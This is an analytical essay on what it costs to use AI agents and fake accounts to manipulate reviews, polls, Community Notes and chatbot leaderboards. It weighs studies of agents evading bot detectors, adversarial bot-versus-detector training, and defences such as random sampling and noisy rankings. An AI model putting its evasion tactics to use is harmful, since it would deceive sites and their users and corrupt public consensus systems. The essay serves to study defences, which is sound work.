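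The same figures show when disguise is worth paying for. With the $6.23 agent, an account at the American guide would cost $6.59. Even if the guide never caught that agent, replacing crude copies would remain cheaper until the guide caught about 94% of them. At the Japanese guide, where each lost account hurts more, the switch would come at about 55%. Expensive accounts should therefore reduce the number of attacks but push the remaining operators to hide better. (At $2 per review, neither guide would be worth attacking with the careful agent.)

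A poll is different because the campaigner gains nothing unless the copies change the result. Without copies, the vote was 400 to 300 against closing the street, so 101 extra votes would reverse it. If closure is worth $10,000 to the campaigner and each account costs $0.41, the attack is profitable until the town catches 99.6% of the copies. No detector in the studies above comes close to that rate without flagging many residents. But if the town caught 99%, the campaigner would have to send about 10,100 accounts to a poll that 700 residents answer, and the town would notice something was wrong long before the campaigner ran out of money.

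#### Time and reuse

Some defenses work by delaying the operator. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Schneier (2026) published a letter purportedly from an AI agent that had $4.75 and a day to turn it into $10. According to the letter, identity checks never stopped the agent in 20 hours, but it was stopped by CAPTCHAs, the poor reputation of its network address, payment services that take two days to pay out, and a forum that deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. This is one unverified anecdote, and the agent had orders not to forge documents. Still, a minimum account age does make it harder to replace lost copies. If a poll requires accounts to be a week old, a campaigner who loses copies on the last day can replace them only with accounts created at least a week earlier.

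An operator can also spread the price of an account over several uses. If a site catches an account with probability *d* after each use, the account lasts 1/*d* uses on average. A $3 account then costs $0.30 per use when *d* is 10%, and $1.50 when *d* is 50%.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, worked out how much effort evasion takes on Community Notes, where X users write and rate short corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simulations on real data, a group of accounts could build up rating histories that made them look like opponents, then all rate the same note helpful. Fewer than ten such ratings per note would have been enough to make up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores appear.

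The estimated cost for one note is $30.50, with $30 for ten accounts and $0.50 for ten ratings. Cheaper AI would hardly change that total, but cheaper accounts could. The estimate of $3 per account may be too high, since it assumes a prepaid phone plan for each one and vendors sell verifications for less. Reusing the ten accounts would spread the $30 over more notes, but X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, so every reuse adds to the evidence against them.

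### Detectors before and after operators adapt

A detector's published accuracy is often measured on agents that made no effort to avoid detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) tested two released detectors on an agent built to escape them. The detectors flagged all 139 sessions from ordinary agents but none of the ten sessions from this one. The same agent reached the page in 71 of 80 tasks on live websites with commercial defences.

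Commercial detectors had trouble with evasive bots even before AI agents were common. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) reports on 507,080 requests that 20 bot services sent to a test site in late 2023. One commercial detector caught 55% of them and another caught 47%. The first caught about 97% of the requests from one service but only 20% of those from another, so its overall rate depended heavily on which services were in the sample.

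That mix changes once a detector is in use. If a detector catches 99% of 900 crude copies and 20% of 100 adapted ones, it catches 911 of the 1,000, or 91%. But 80 of the 89 it misses are adapted. If the operators of the crude copies then give up, the detection rate falls towards 20% even though the detector hasn't changed.

#### When the detector can learn too

Evasion tests have the opposite bias if they let the operator adapt but not the detector. Nilforushan's team also trained new classifiers on their agent's output. Classifiers that had seen only cruder imitations of human typing and mouse movement did no better than guessing at detecting the agent. Given one human recording and one of the agent's, the new classifiers would pick out the agent's about 68% of the time for typing and 72% for mouse movement, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy, since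 classifiers could tell the cruder imitations from people almost perfectly.

An agent that gets past a site's defences can also still be distinguishable from a person. Two of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested passed every defence, yet a combination of network, header and browser details separated all six from people. The human visits came from only two computers, so agents may be harder to tell apart from real visitors, who are more varied.

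The clearest study of both sides adapting is *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025), in which Kong, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write posts for fake Twitter accounts and set it against a detector that used each account's profile, posts and follower links. In each round, the detector retrained on the bot's latest posts, and the bot then trained to write posts that the new detector classified as human.

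Over the rounds, the current detector's F1 for recognising people (not bots) fell from 0.851 to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550 against the current bot. Against the final bot, all five versions of the detector averaged 0.452, so the four older ones averaged about 0.43. Retraining helped, but it did not restore the original F1.

The bot always faced a detector it had trained against, while that detector had trained only on the bot's previous version. The levelling off at 0.550 is therefore not evidence of a stable balance. A site would do better than this if it retrained its detector just after an operator adapted, and worse if it retrained once a year. The whole contest took about ten hours per online community on eight consumer graphics cards.

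The bot also received the detector's rating of how human each draft seemed, whereas a real operator usually sees only whether an account survives, perhaps weeks later. The $6.23 survey agent had a similar advantage, since its designer could try it on the tests beforehand.

Sites don't know which accounts are copies, so they lack labelled examples to retrain on. Kath and colleagues describe how language models can label large amounts of data, saving safety teams weeks of manual work. In one project they cite, three models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as ones trained on experts' labels. Such labelling could speed up retraining against a new style of abuse, but sites could not use it to find out who operates an account.

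A redesigned detector can also regain accuracy but wrongly flag honest users. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) used three small language models to judge 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. Attacks that altered the bot accounts' text reduced accuracy by up to 48%. A new system that combined several models kept accuracy at about 86% under attack, but it labelled about 13% of the human accounts as bots.

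On an evenly split test, those two numbers imply that it caught about 85% of the bots. On a site with 200 copies among 10,000 accounts, it would catch 170 copies and wrongly flag about 1,270 honest people, for a precision of 12%. The system could pick out accounts for a quick extra check, but it is hardly precise enough to justify bans.

### What the copies have to do anyway

Copies can vary their timing, wording and hardware, but they still have to cast the vote, praise the product or move the price. Honest supporters do these things too, so a site has to find how the copies' choices differ from theirs.

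Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested this in a simulation of Chatbot Arena. They calculated how probable each user's series of votes would be for an ordinary visitor. This distinguished ordinary visitors from copies that promoted one model and voted at random in all other contests, but not from copies that followed the public ranking in those other contests.

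The researchers then had the site publish a ranking with small random errors. Copies that relied on this ranking repeated its errors in their votes and became detectable again. Larger errors exposed more copies but also gave honest readers a worse ranking. The method works only if the copies need the ranking. An AI agent could instead read both answers and vote for the better one whenever its favoured model wasn't involved.

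X chose a defence that doesn't require it to identify copies. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. An operator can't control which accounts X asks. If X asked a random 1% of accounts, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample, which would raise the cost of the $30.50 attack to about $3,000. Four of the study's authors work for X, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the result.

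A city website could do the same with a poll. If it has 100,000 honest account holders and 300 copies, and it invites 1,000 accounts at random, about three copies will be invited. Even if only a tenth of the invited honest people answer, the poll will get about 100 honest answers and only about three from copies.

When the aim is money, someone also has to receive the proceeds. A trader who uses copies to move a price must eventually take the profit, and anyone can see which restaurant a set of fake reviews favours. But the beneficiary isn't always the operator. A rival could post clumsy fake praise for a restaurant to get it punished, so it is safer for a site to discount suspicious reviews than to penalise the restaurant.

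### Small campaigns and large ones

If a restaurant gets about 100 reviews a month from people who act independently, the number will typically vary by about its square root, or ten. Ten fakes would look like an ordinary good month, but 100 would stand out. At a restaurant with 10,000 reviews a month, the number varies by about 100, so 100 fakes could go unnoticed, but they would be only 1% of the reviews. In practice, review counts vary more than this because a television programme, for example, can bring in many customers at once, so more fakes could go unnoticed.

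As a poll grows, the number of copies an operator needs grows faster than the number that can hide. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the number of manipulations needed to promote a model rises roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard's dataset. On that basis, an operator needs about 100 times as many copies for a poll 100 times as large, but only about ten times as many can pass as chance variation.

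Simulations by Huang and colleagues show that manipulating a ranking is harder to hide when the operator seeks a larger gain. A model in fifth place had 47,703 votes, a total that would vary by about 218 by chance. Raising it one place took 322 extra votes, which a site could mistake for luck. Raising it to first took 3,127 extra votes, about 14 times the chance variation.

The attacker also had to go through 206,000 contests to cast those 3,127 votes, abstaining about 98% of the time because the model rarely came up. If the site allowed 100 contests per account, the attack would need 2,060 accounts, which would cost about $540 at $0.26 each or $6,180 at $3 each. The method of Min and colleagues wastes far fewer contests because it also rigs those between other models.

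Large campaigns may even show up in verification prices before they begin. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns were buying. The Cambridge researchers found no rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can easily be used to reach people in another. An operator who bought only a few dozen verifications would not move any of these prices.

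Methods that look for dense clusters can also miss small groups. A site that ignores every account with fewer than 50 links to others, to avoid flagging honest users, would miss an operator with 40 copies. An operator with 300 copies could try to split them into eight such groups, but would have to pay for eight setups that don't resemble one another.

A small campaign can achieve more when the contest is close. In Westwood's seven election polls, between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. With about 1,600 respondents per poll, chance alone moves the number who choose a given candidate by about 20, so looking for a surge in a candidate's support would have missed most campaigns of that size.
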